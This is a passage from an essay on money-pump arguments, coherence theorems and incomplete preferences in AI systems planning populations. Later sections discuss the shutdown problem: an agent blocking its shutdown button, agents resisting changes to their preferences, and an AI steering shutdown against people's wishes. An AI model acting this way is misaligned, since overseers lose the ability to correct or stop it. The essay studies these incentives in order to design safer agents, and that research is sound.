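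The usual reply is that the system should look ahead. If it knows all the offers in advance, it can predict that it would trade R for P−. Switching from Q to R therefore means ending with P−, which is worse than Q by Dominance Addition. So the system would stop at Q, which it prefers to P, and lose nothing. Gustafsson accepts this reply to the standard pump, because losing to someone who knows more than you is not a sign of irrationality.

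But other pumps work even against an agent with foresight. In the one that Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, devised, the losing offer comes first. The system has P and receives up to three offers, which stop as soon as it accepts one:

1. Exchange P for P−.
2. Exchange P for R.
3. Exchange P for Q.

At the third offer the agent would take Q, which it prefers to P. So the second offer is in effect a choice between R and Q, and it would take R. That makes the first offer a choice between P− and R, and it takes P−. It would have kept P by refusing all three offers.

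An earlier pump, in which the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses, also works against agents with foresight. But it requires the agent to trust its own future rationality even after making an irrational choice, which is a lot to assume. The newer pump doesn't need this assumption because a rational agent accepts the first offer and never reaches the others. It also extends to cycles of any length.

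A defender of cycles could argue that no one could set up such a pump with populations. On one view of identity, each person could have come into existence only through the causal history that actually produced them. The same 990 extra people then could not appear in both Q and R if different sequences of events led to each. Gustafsson rejects this view by comparing it with the claim that each person could die only in the way they actually will. That claim is implausible, and he thinks the beginning of a life should be no different from its end.

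Another response is to make a plan and keep to it. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the standard pump treats each choice as if it were the agent's last. A system could decide at the start to refuse all three offers. But at the third offer it would have to keep P while preferring Q, and Gustafsson considers it irrational to choose against one's preference. If the system changed its preferences so that it no longer preferred Q to P, he would count that as a success for the argument.

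### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

The pump against gaps does not force the agent to lose anything, so Gustafsson needs further premises to show that gaps are irrational. He first argues that the system should never have switched from P+ to R:

1. Making both switches is irrational, because the system knowingly ends with P when it could have kept P+.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
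3. The second switch is not irrational. P+ is no longer available by then, and P is not worse than R. This step relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options an agent can still reach affect what it is rational to choose.
4. The first switch is therefore irrational if the second follows it.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent actually does later, so the first switch is irrational even if the system then keeps R.

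This leads to a precautionary rule. If an agent can have X, it should take X rather than move on to a choice between a slightly worse version of X and some Y that it does not prefer to that version. An agent that follows this rule keeps P+ and avoids the money pump.

Gustafsson then uses the rule of precaution to build a pump that does force a loss. The system starts with P+ and receives up to four offers, which again stop when it accepts one. R− is a slightly worse version of R.

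| Offer | If the system accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P: 10 people at 100 | it receives offer 2 |
| 2 | P−: 10 people at 99 | it receives offer 3 |
| 3 | R: 1,000 people at 3 | it receives offer 4 |
| 4 | R−: 1,000 people at 2.9 | it keeps P+ |

At offer 4, R− and P+ form a gap, so the system might choose either. At offer 3, it therefore accepts R as a precaution against ending up with R−. Offer 2 is then effectively a choice between P− and R, which also form a gap, so it might again choose either. At offer 1, it accepts P as a precaution against ending up with P−. The system ends with ten people at 100, although it could have kept them at 101 by refusing every offer.

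For the last step to completeness, Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation. His argument therefore doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to meet this series of offers.

Gustafsson's defence of the other axioms depends on this result, because his arguments for transitivity and independence assume completeness. His earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that a money pump for transitivity fails if incomplete preferences are permissible, but works if the preferences are complete and merely indeterminate. A designer who follows Broome in treating gaps as vagueness therefore can't use those gaps to avoid the money pump.

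The weakest part of the argument for completeness is the rule of precaution. The system accepts a sure loss at offer 1 because it might otherwise choose something worse at offer 2, yet it could refuse offer 2. Gustafsson grants that the rule may seem puzzling when an agent is certain how it would choose later, but he replies that his argument assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do. He says that anyone who thinks the agent should hold to its earlier intention is rejecting decision-tree separability.

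### Thornley's reply

Writers on AI safety have often made a stronger claim, that mathematics has already settled the matter. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs their argument:

1. There are "coherence theorems" showing that unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
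2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes completeness as an axiom and does not mention exploitation. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

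One commenter compared the title of Thornley's post to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because nobody has proved Arrow's assumptions. Thornley granted that the theorems could count as coherence theorems in a looser sense, but said the first premise would still be false. The remaining arguments are money-pump arguments, which are not theorems because they rest on assumptions that someone can reasonably deny.

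Thornley rejects the assumption that an advanced agent will ignore its past choices. He proposes that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that gave up P+ for R would then refuse P, because P is worse than P+. It could keep R instead without going against its preferences, since R is not worse than P.

Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it reasons backwards from the last choice. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. It looked ahead before turning down X, so at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. Suppose also that the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, and that the agent prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, which contradicts the claim that at least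 one of the two is not.

The rule also changes Gustafsson's four-offer pump. The system would refuse R− at offer 4 and P− at offer 2, because it would already have turned down R and P respectively. Refusing offer 1 can therefore lead only to R or P+. R is not worse than P, and P+ is better than P, so precaution now favours refusing offer 1.

An agent with cyclic preferences may have to turn down an option it prefers to the one it holds in order to follow the rule. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, an agent that has refused P− and R must refuse Q at the third offer, because it prefers R to Q. It keeps P and avoids the loss, even though it prefers Q to P. An agent with gaps can follow the rule without ever doing this, so gaps have a considerable advantage over cycles for a designer choosing between them.

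John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, had suggested that an agent trade only for something strictly better, a policy like Bewley's status quo rule. This stops the two-switch pump, but it can make the agent miss gains. Suppose the agent starts with P and could switch to R and then to P+. Under this policy it refuses R, so ten people stay at 100 when they could have been at 101.

### Yudkowsky's answer

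Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing on coherence Thornley had criticised, replied in the comments that he could supply the arguments for transitivity and completeness that the complete class theorem lacked. For transitivity, he would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each trade around the cycle. For completeness, he would take any two goods the agent could not compare and swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, since an agent with no preference between them would presumably not object.

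Thornley replied that the first argument rules out only cyclic preferences, and that transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles. The second argument fails against his rule because an agent following that rule rejects the swap that would complete the money pump.

Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of something powerful that is neither an expected-utility maximiser nor dominated. He compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock can be represented as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete.

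The settlement planner is a more useful example. It may choose either option when offered P+ and R, or when offered R and P, but it never chooses P when it could have P+. Its preferences are incomplete by the small improvement test, but it avoids the pumps above if it follows Thornley's rule and has foresight.

This does not show that such systems would be as capable as expected-utility maximisers. One commenter asked for a realistic case of a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences, and the planner is hardly that. Thornley himself thought that someone who built the most powerful agent they could, with little understanding of it, might well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximiser.

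### Petersen's theorem

Thornley's rule refers only to options the agent has already turned down, so it needs foresight to cover the first choice in a series. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which compares whole plans. At each choice, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable among those still available. It then picks any of these plans that was not strictly dominated earlier by another of them.

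At the start, the settlement planner has three plans: keep P+, switch to R and stay there, or switch twice and end with P. Ending with P is worse than keeping P+, so the planner chooses one of the other two plans. If it switches to R, P is acceptable when compared with R alone. But the planner keeps R, because P is worse than the P+ it could have kept and R is not. If the planner starts with P and can switch to R and then to P+, the rule excludes staying with P, whereas Wentworth's policy would have required it.

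Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it is both unexploitable and opportunistic. An unexploitable agent's preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it. The theorems show that agents that follow the rule are invulnerable if the decision tree has finitely many steps, their preferences stay the same, and no chain of "at least as good as" leads back to its start through a strict preference. This last condition, called Suzumura consistency, is weaker than transitivity. It holds exactly when the preferences have a completion, so it allows the critical band but rules out the cycle of P, Q and R.

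With transitive preferences and no uncertainty, the main idea of the proof is short:

1. There are finitely many plans and no cycles, so at least one plan is undominated. The agent starts to follow such a plan.
2. At every later choice, the rest of that plan is still available. Nothing now available is better, because it would also have been available at the start.
3. The agent therefore always has an acceptable option that was not dominated earlier, and it can choose that option without acting against its preferences.
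4. Whatever it ends with is undominated among all the outcomes it could have reached.

Petersen extends the result to chance events, where a plan states what to do after each event. The agent compares plans by their expected value under each of its value functions. An undominated plan stays undominated after each event, because if a better continuation were available, including it would have made the whole plan better. The simplest version of the result requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition is unnecessary if the agent applies the rule by reasoning backwards from the end.

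The economists Cubitt and Sugden had already shown in *On money pumps* (2001) that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps and, in their formal sense, maximally opportunist. They had to add two further conditions to derive an ordinary ranking from maximal opportunism.

Invulnerability is a modest guarantee, however. It protects the ten people in P+ only because the system once had P+ as an option. A system that starts with R, and has never had a better plan for those ten people, may still switch to a plan in which they live at −100. The rule prevents bad series of choices but does not narrow the gaps in the system's preferences.

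### Past choices and memory

Both rules can make an agent choose differently between the same two options depending on how it reached them. A system that starts with R is allowed to switch to P, but one that gave up P+ for R is not. Gustafsson regards this as a version of the sunk-cost fallacy. P+ is no longer available, so he sees no reason for it to affect a choice between R and P. He grants that a similar rule, on which an agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers not to, would block his argument for completeness if rationality required agents to follow it. But he finds nothing irrational in abandoning a plan for an option that is no worse.

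Thornley replies that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas people who predict the behaviour of AI want to know what advanced systems will do. Even if it would be rational to ignore the past, a system might not ignore it, particularly if its designer had built in the rule. The designer only needs the system to follow the rule, not to show that breaking it would be irrational, and following it never requires the system to choose a less preferred option. This reply seems to me sufficient for engineering purposes, but it does not refute Gustafsson's philosophical argument for anyone who accepts separability.

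*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post about Gustafsson's book, rejects separability altogether. It argues that in some problems, agents succeed only if they consider branches of the decision tree that they can no longer reach.

Following the rule also takes memory. If the planner forgets that it once had P+, nothing stops it from accepting P. This could easily happen if an AI agent starts each session without a record of the last, or if one copy makes the first switch and another copy makes the second. The record can be fairly short. An agent that remembers turning down P+ need not also remember turning down P, because, by transitivity, anything worse than P is also worse than P+.

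Unexpected losses of options are a harder problem. Suppose the planner gives up P+ for R, and R then becomes impossible, leaving only P and P−. Both are worse than P+, so Thornley's rule as stated forbids both. His proof excludes this case by assuming that the agent knows its future options, but a system in use will not always know them. A sensible designer would let the planner take P, the better of the two, by adding an exception for cases where an option disappears through no choice of the planner's.

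### Whether the rule hides a complete ranking

When the planner gives up P+ for R and then refuses P, it behaves exactly like a system with a single critical level of 1, so an observer who saw only those choices would have no reason to suspect a gap in its preferences. The same is true of any single series of choices that ends in an undominated outcome, because some completion of the preferences ranks that outcome first.

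Petersen, in a section written with Eric Chen, replies that an agent may choose something its preferences do not require. In their example, a mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. Similarly, the planner may keep P+ the next time it faces the same offers, whereas a system with a critical level of 1 would switch to R every time. A small improvement to P+ would not settle the planner's choice, though it would if P+ and R were tied.

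A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal merely moves all the narrowing of the agent's options to the first step. This is a fair description when the series of offers is known. The gap lets the planner choose any undominated plan at the start, but its later choices have to fit that plan. That may be enough for a designer who wants to avoid Pareto failures. It is less useful to one who wants the system to treat R and P as an open question each time they come up, for example by asking a person. Whether an agent would also have reason to change its preferences and close the gaps permanently is a separate question.

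### Whether AI systems would avoid exploitation

Even if every agent with incomplete preferences were exploitable, it would not follow that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. Adam Bales examines this inference in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). According to a summary by Riley Harris, we could predict how AI systems will behave if three claims were true: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximise expected utility. Bales argues that all three are false.

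Thornley's and Petersen's rules are evidence against the second claim. The first is doubtful because training can remove only weaknesses that hurt a system's performance during training. Under Gustafsson's principle about luck, an unlikely pump matters as much as a likely one, but a system that never encounters a pump isn't harmed by being vulnerable to it, and guarding against every possible pump takes effort. The pressure to remove such weaknesses would be greater on a system that trades in financial markets, where other traders profit from finding them, than on one that schedules hospital appointments.

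Gustafsson also discusses a difficulty for the third claim. If an agent may distinguish outcomes as finely as it likes, any series of choices can be made to look consistent. *On Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who pays to move from city to city and ends up where they started. They seem to have been money-pumped, but they may care about the journey as well as where they live. Gustafsson avoids this problem by treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational not to be indifferent between them. Someone predicting an AI system's behaviour can't rely on that restriction, because the system's preferences may depend on differences that a philosopher would call irrational to care about. Knowing that the system maximises the expected value of some utility function therefore reveals little about its behaviour unless we also know what the function depends on.

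An agent that cannot be represented exactly as an expected-utility maximiser may still behave like one in practice. One commenter on Thornley's post pointed out that a very powerful AI might violate the axioms only in one trivial case that never arises. Thornley replied that he was arguing against a weaker claim, that every agent without a utility function would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

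*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* draws on Thornley, Bales and Petersen to argue that maximising expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. It suggests building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a limited task but do not fit a single utility function.

Limiting the task would not remove the need for a rule about past choices, because an agent with incomplete preferences can be money-pumped even if nobody tries to exploit it. A planning system that people consult every year, with somewhat different options each time, could give up P+ for R one year and R for P the next. Each decision would look defensible, but the ten people would be worse off than under the original plan.

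## Whether agents would make their own preferences complete

An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid money pumps by following a rule about its past choices, but it might still do better without the gaps. A capable agent might then fill them, and the designer would end up with a complete ranking that she never chose.

### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee in which each member has a complete ranking and can veto any change. The model combines a multi-utility ranking with the rule of keeping the status quo unless something is better.

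Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent set of incomplete preferences. Two members are enough to represent the ranking that puts R (1,000 people at welfare 3) above Q (ten at 101 and 990 at 1) and doesn't rank P (ten at 100) against either. One member ranks the populations R, Q, P from best to worst, and the other ranks them P, R, Q. The members don't have to be separate parts of a machine, because the model describes only the agent's choices. The committee has no hidden preference between P and R, and it keeps whichever it already has.

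Wentworth later changed his mind after Nate Soares persuaded him that the members would make deals with each other. Soares recounts one of their conversations in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) concludes that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them.

### The contract argument

Suppose an agent has two value functions and expects to receive one of two offers, each equally likely:

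| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Swap A | +5 | −1 |
| Swap B | −1 | +5 |

If the agent judges each swap as it comes, it refuses both, because each is worse under one of the functions. If it commits beforehand to accepting whichever swap comes, its expected gain is (5 − 1)/2 = 2 under each function.

The agent then acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of the two functions. With weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, Swap A is worth 6w − 1 and Swap B is worth 5 − 6w. Both are positive for any w between 1/6 and 5/6.

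Wentworth and Lorell's own example is about two people, David and John, who share a pizza and assign these utilities to three of the toppings:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they both give up these vetoes, they can get from mushroom to pepperoni in two steps.

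Sometimes a simple agreement would favour one of them too much. Suppose they will start with mushroom with probability 1/4 and anchovy with probability 3/4. They will then get one offer, which is to swap mushroom for anchovy if they have mushroom, or anchovy for pepperoni if they have anchovy. If both gave up their vetoes, David would lose 1/4 on average. They can fix this by drawing a random number when they sign, so that David gives up his veto with probability only 1/3. They then still end with anchovy with probability 3/4, but otherwise they get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Each of them gains 1/4 on average.

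Wentworth and Lorell extend this to any three options where one is better than another and the third is unranked against both, the pattern that the small improvement test detects. They argue that as long as this pattern remains, some randomised agreement moves probability from the worse option to the better one without changing the third option's probability. Once no such pattern is left, a utility function can describe the agent's choices.

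### When a contract is worth making

The agent has to know roughly which offers to expect. If Swap A is offered with probability p, a commitment to accept both swaps is worth 6p − 1 on average under the first function and 5 − 6p under the second. If p is above 5/6 or below 1/6, the commitment loses value on average under one of them.

The case for a contract also depends on the number of offers, and is much stronger for a system that makes many similar choices. After a single offer, either swap leaves the agent worse off under one function, so neither possible result is better than making no swap. Anyone who accepts Negative Dominance would therefore deny that the commitment is an improvement. But after ten offers, the agent is ahead under both functions unless the same swap has come up at least nine times, which has a probability of about 2%.

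A committee also has to be able to bind itself. When Swap A arrives, it is still worse under the second function, so the member with that function would block the swap if it still had a veto. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agent is oddly inconsistent, since it looks ahead when it makes the contract but not when it trades. They reply that the foresight could come from something else, such as a designer, evolution or the training process.

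Some gaps cannot be closed by trading. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* imagined that John and David each want to live, but some swaps would require one of them to die. No later swap could make up for that, because death is irreversible. Another commenter pointed out that the burden of making contracts may outweigh the gains.

Finally, the value functions have to be paired with the same probabilities. If they are, every policy that cannot be improved under one function without a loss under another maximises some fixed weighted sum of their expected values. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this fails when beliefs differ. In its example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get a value of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives Alice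 the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each of them expects 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No fixed weights produce this policy. The robot has to give more weight to whoever predicted the colour better.

This problem affects a system that combines the views of many people, but not an agent with one set of beliefs and several value functions. The people in such a system might therefore agree on bets instead of a single complete ranking.

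### Getting the gain without filling the gaps

Thornley, who had argued that no theorem forces agents to have complete preferences, replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the contract helps only an agent that vetoes swaps one at a time. An agent can instead compare whole plans and rule out any plan that another available plan beats. In the example with two swaps, it has four plans:

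| Plan | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only Swap A | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only Swap B | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| Accept both swaps | +2 | +2 |

The agent rules out refusing both swaps, because accepting both is better. It may choose any of the other three plans, and may choose a different one next time. It also needs no contract to carry out its plan, because each swap offers something unranked against what it has, so accepting never means taking something worse.

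Thornley sees a dilemma for the contract argument. If the agent looks ahead, it can already avoid dominated plans. If it doesn't, it never learns what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. The argument still applies when a far-sighted designer or training process sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but a designer who wants preference gaps can leave them in.

Even then, filling a gap in an agent's preferences may not help. In another of Thornley's examples, a short-sighted agent has to choose between A and B, which it cannot rank. Half the time, choosing B would lead to an offer of A+, an improved version of A. The other half, choosing A would lead to an offer of B+, an improved version of B. Whether the agent always picks A, always picks B or tosses a coin, it misses an improvement half the time. If the first situation occurs 60% of the time, always picking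 B reduces the misses to 40%, but the agent then never ends up with A or B+.

Wentworth answered that a real agent may look ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley replied that the agent can include the probability of each offer in its plans. This seems right for offers the agent has thought of, but some offers will surprise it.

### Gaps and surprises

Sami Petersen, whose rule for comparing whole plans protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps, calls the filling of gaps through repeated choice "trammelling". According to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, how much of it happens depends on what the agent knew when it chose:

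| What the agent faces | Does repeated choice fill gaps? |
|---|---|
| Offers that it foresaw or assigned probabilities to | No |
| Surprise offers of outcomes it had already considered | No |
| Surprise offers of new outcomes | Sometimes, up to a limit |

For example, suppose a planner with a critical band from 0 to 5 thinks it has to choose between P+ (ten people at 101) and R, and picks R. If it unexpectedly gets to choose between them again, it may pick either. But if it unexpectedly gets the chance to switch from R to P instead, it has to refuse, because P is worse than the P+ it could have had. Its past choice settles how it chooses between R and P, although its preferences do not rank them.

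Petersen's limit applies when outcomes fall into separate classes and the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. At least one outcome from each class then remains open to the agent, however many choices it makes. This fits the proposal in Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* to train agents that have no preference between episodes of different lengths. The classes are the possible lengths, and the agent can still choose freely among the best episodes of each length.

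A critical band does not divide populations into classes like this. A population of 1,000 people at 100 is better than both P and R at every level in the band, yet P and R are unranked against each other. The designer can rely only on the weaker result that the agent's choice stays open among options that are mutually unranked and not worse than any other outcome in the decision problem.

The results about foreseen offers did not satisfy Wentworth either. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he argued that what matters for shutdown is the agent's behavior, particularly whether it would spend resources to move from one side of a gap to the other. Another commenter pointed out that an agent may cross a gap on purpose. For example, a planner might create the 1,000 people in R only because it expected to replace that plan with P+ later. Gaps therefore do not stop a far-sighted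 system from steering between the options.

Thornley concedes that even if an agent has nothing to gain from filling the gaps in its preferences, it may not mind if something else fills them. An agent usually has a reason to resist changes to its preferences, because with different preferences it would choose things that it now considers worse. But if a gap is filled consistently, the agent only starts to choose reliably between options that it now considers equally permissible, so it has no such reason to resist. Thornley thought this a serious limitation and suggested that developers might train the agent to value keeping its current pattern of preferences.

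Some people might want to fill gaps in their preferences simply because they dislike having them. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* offers an economic model of people who find a set of options less attractive if it contains even one pair they cannot rank. A designer has no obvious reason to build this aversion into an AI system.

### What completion does to the original principles

With the critical band from 0 to 5, R is better than Q, so every completion of the ranking satisfies Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. By the impossibility theorem, each completion must therefore violate Dominance Addition or Quality, which the incomplete ranking satisfied only uncertainly.

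If the system fills its gaps with a weighted sum, the weights amount to a critical level. Giving weight w to the value at c = 5 and 1 − w to the value at c = 0 is the same as using a single critical level of 5w. The result for P, Q and R depends on where this level falls:

| Single critical level | Order | Dominance Addition | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.01 | R, Q, P | satisfied | violated |
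| Between 1.01 and 2.02 | R, P, Q | violated | violated |
| Above 2.02 | P, R, Q | violated | satisfied |

A compromise between the two value functions can thus be worse for the principles than either extreme.

At the extremes, a critical level of c = 0 brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, and c = 5 brings back the Sadistic Conclusion. With c = 5, the system would rather add ten people at welfare −100 (a value of −1,050) than 990 people at welfare 1 (−3,960). Equal weights give c = 2.5, and the system still prefers adding the ten people (−1,025) to adding the 990 (−1,485).

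Randomising the completion, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest, turns the partial order into what Eckersley called a probability distribution over total orders. His lower bound then applies, so at least one of the three principles is violated with probability 1/3 or more. If the system draws its critical level uniformly from the band, the probability of violation is about 40% for Quality and 80% for Dominance Addition. After the draw, the system keeps to one ranking, which is certain to violate at least one of the principles.

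Arrow's theorem shows why the size of gains matters. If the committee members reported only how they rank the options, a complete ranking that met Arrow's other conditions would make one member a dictator. A contract avoids this by comparing how much each member gains and loses. But if one function measures total welfare and another measures average welfare, these amounts are in different units, and the size of the weights means little until someone decides how to convert between the units.

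A system cannot complete its ranking of endless futures without giving up Pareto or finite anonymity, because no explicit complete ranking satisfies both. It could keep both only by filling gaps as they came up, without ever completing the ranking.

### Who would set the weights

The contract argument does not identify a single set of weights. Accepting both swaps in the first example is consistent with any weight between 1/6 and 5/6, and Wentworth and Lorell leave the choice among possible agreements as a bargaining problem. The agreements the members can reach depend partly on which offers they expect, and those expectations have nothing to do with ethics.

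Suppose a planner with the same band, from c = 0 to c = 5, is equally likely to be able to add a person at 4 or to cancel the planned creation of a person at 1. Adding the person is worth +4 at c = 0 and −1 at c = 5, while cancelling is worth −1 at c = 0 and +4 at c = 5. An agreement to accept whichever offer comes has an expected value of 1.5 at both ends of the band, and is consistent with any single critical level between 1 and 4.

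Now suppose the person the planner might add would be at 2 instead of 4. Adding this person is worth +2 at c = 0 and −3 at c = 5, so the agreement is still worth 0.5 at each end. But the agreement is now consistent only with a critical level between 1 and 2. At almost every level in that range, the planner violates both Dominance Addition and Quality when it compares P, Q and R. The agreement is an improvement according to both value functions, although it leads the planner to the ranking its designer would probably like least.

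The planner also cannot safely settle each case separately. If it adds a person at welfare 1 because that is good at c = 0, and cancels the addition of a person at welfare 4 because that is good at c = 5, the population stays the same size but total welfare falls by 3, which is worse at every critical level in the band. A planner that fills gaps therefore has a reason to use the same critical level everywhere, but then one bargain would affect all its other decisions.

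People outside the committee cannot veto these bargains. A comment on *What's hard about the shutdown problem* makes a similar point about an AI that takes control away from people by causing shutdown when they don't want it and preventing it when they do, even though the overall probability of shutdown stays the same. Likewise, if a designer wanted a planner to ask people whenever it could not rank P and R, choosing each option as often as people would have would not be enough.

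### Blocking or steering the change

As a precaution, designers could deny the system the power to rewrite its objective. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* notes that people still design the procedures by which AI systems change their objectives. For now, this gives designers some control over how a system could fill gaps in its preferences. But training can also lead a system to favour one of two options it previously left unranked, without the system deciding to do so. Making it compare whole plans removes the incentive for a contract but does not prevent this change.

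Training can also push agents towards incomplete preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues that builds on Thornley's method of training preference gaps between episodes of different lengths. It is less clear how to train such gaps between populations, where the designer wants the system to leave P and R unranked but not to create each of them half the time.

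It is safer not to rely on gaps for anything essential. In the comments on *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Thornley argues that repeated choice can turn a gap into a preference but cannot reverse an existing preference. In his example, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone or block it. Leaving it alone gives the agent 1 in the first period, while blocking it gives 0, and both give the same amount in any later period the agent reaches. So whenever shutdown comes, the agent has done better by leaving the button alone. If it already prefers that action for this reason, filling the gaps between shorter and longer episodes should not change its choice. This protection works only if the agent keeps its preferences between actions when it fills gaps between outcomes.

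A designer can apply the same idea to populations. If the system must never prefer adding ten terrible lives to adding 990 mildly good ones, she should make it rank adding the good lives higher instead of leaving the pair unranked. With a critical band, that means lowering the top of the band to below about 2.03, the level at which the two additions are equally good. But the top also has to stay above 2.02 to keep R from being better than P. For larger numbers of mildly good lives, no band meets both requirements, so she has to leave some of these pairs unranked or give up one of the principles.

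The designer can still let the system fill some gaps safely. If the band shrinks from 0–5 to 0–2.5, adding a person at 4 becomes an improvement instead of neutral. P remains unranked against both Q and R, so neither Dominance Addition nor Quality is violated. She could allow agreements that narrow the band this far and require human approval for any that would narrow it further. To check whether the system has passed that limit, she can apply the small improvement test to P and R from time to time. The test could reveal a tie, or it could reveal a new preference if the system always picks the same option even after the other is slightly improved.
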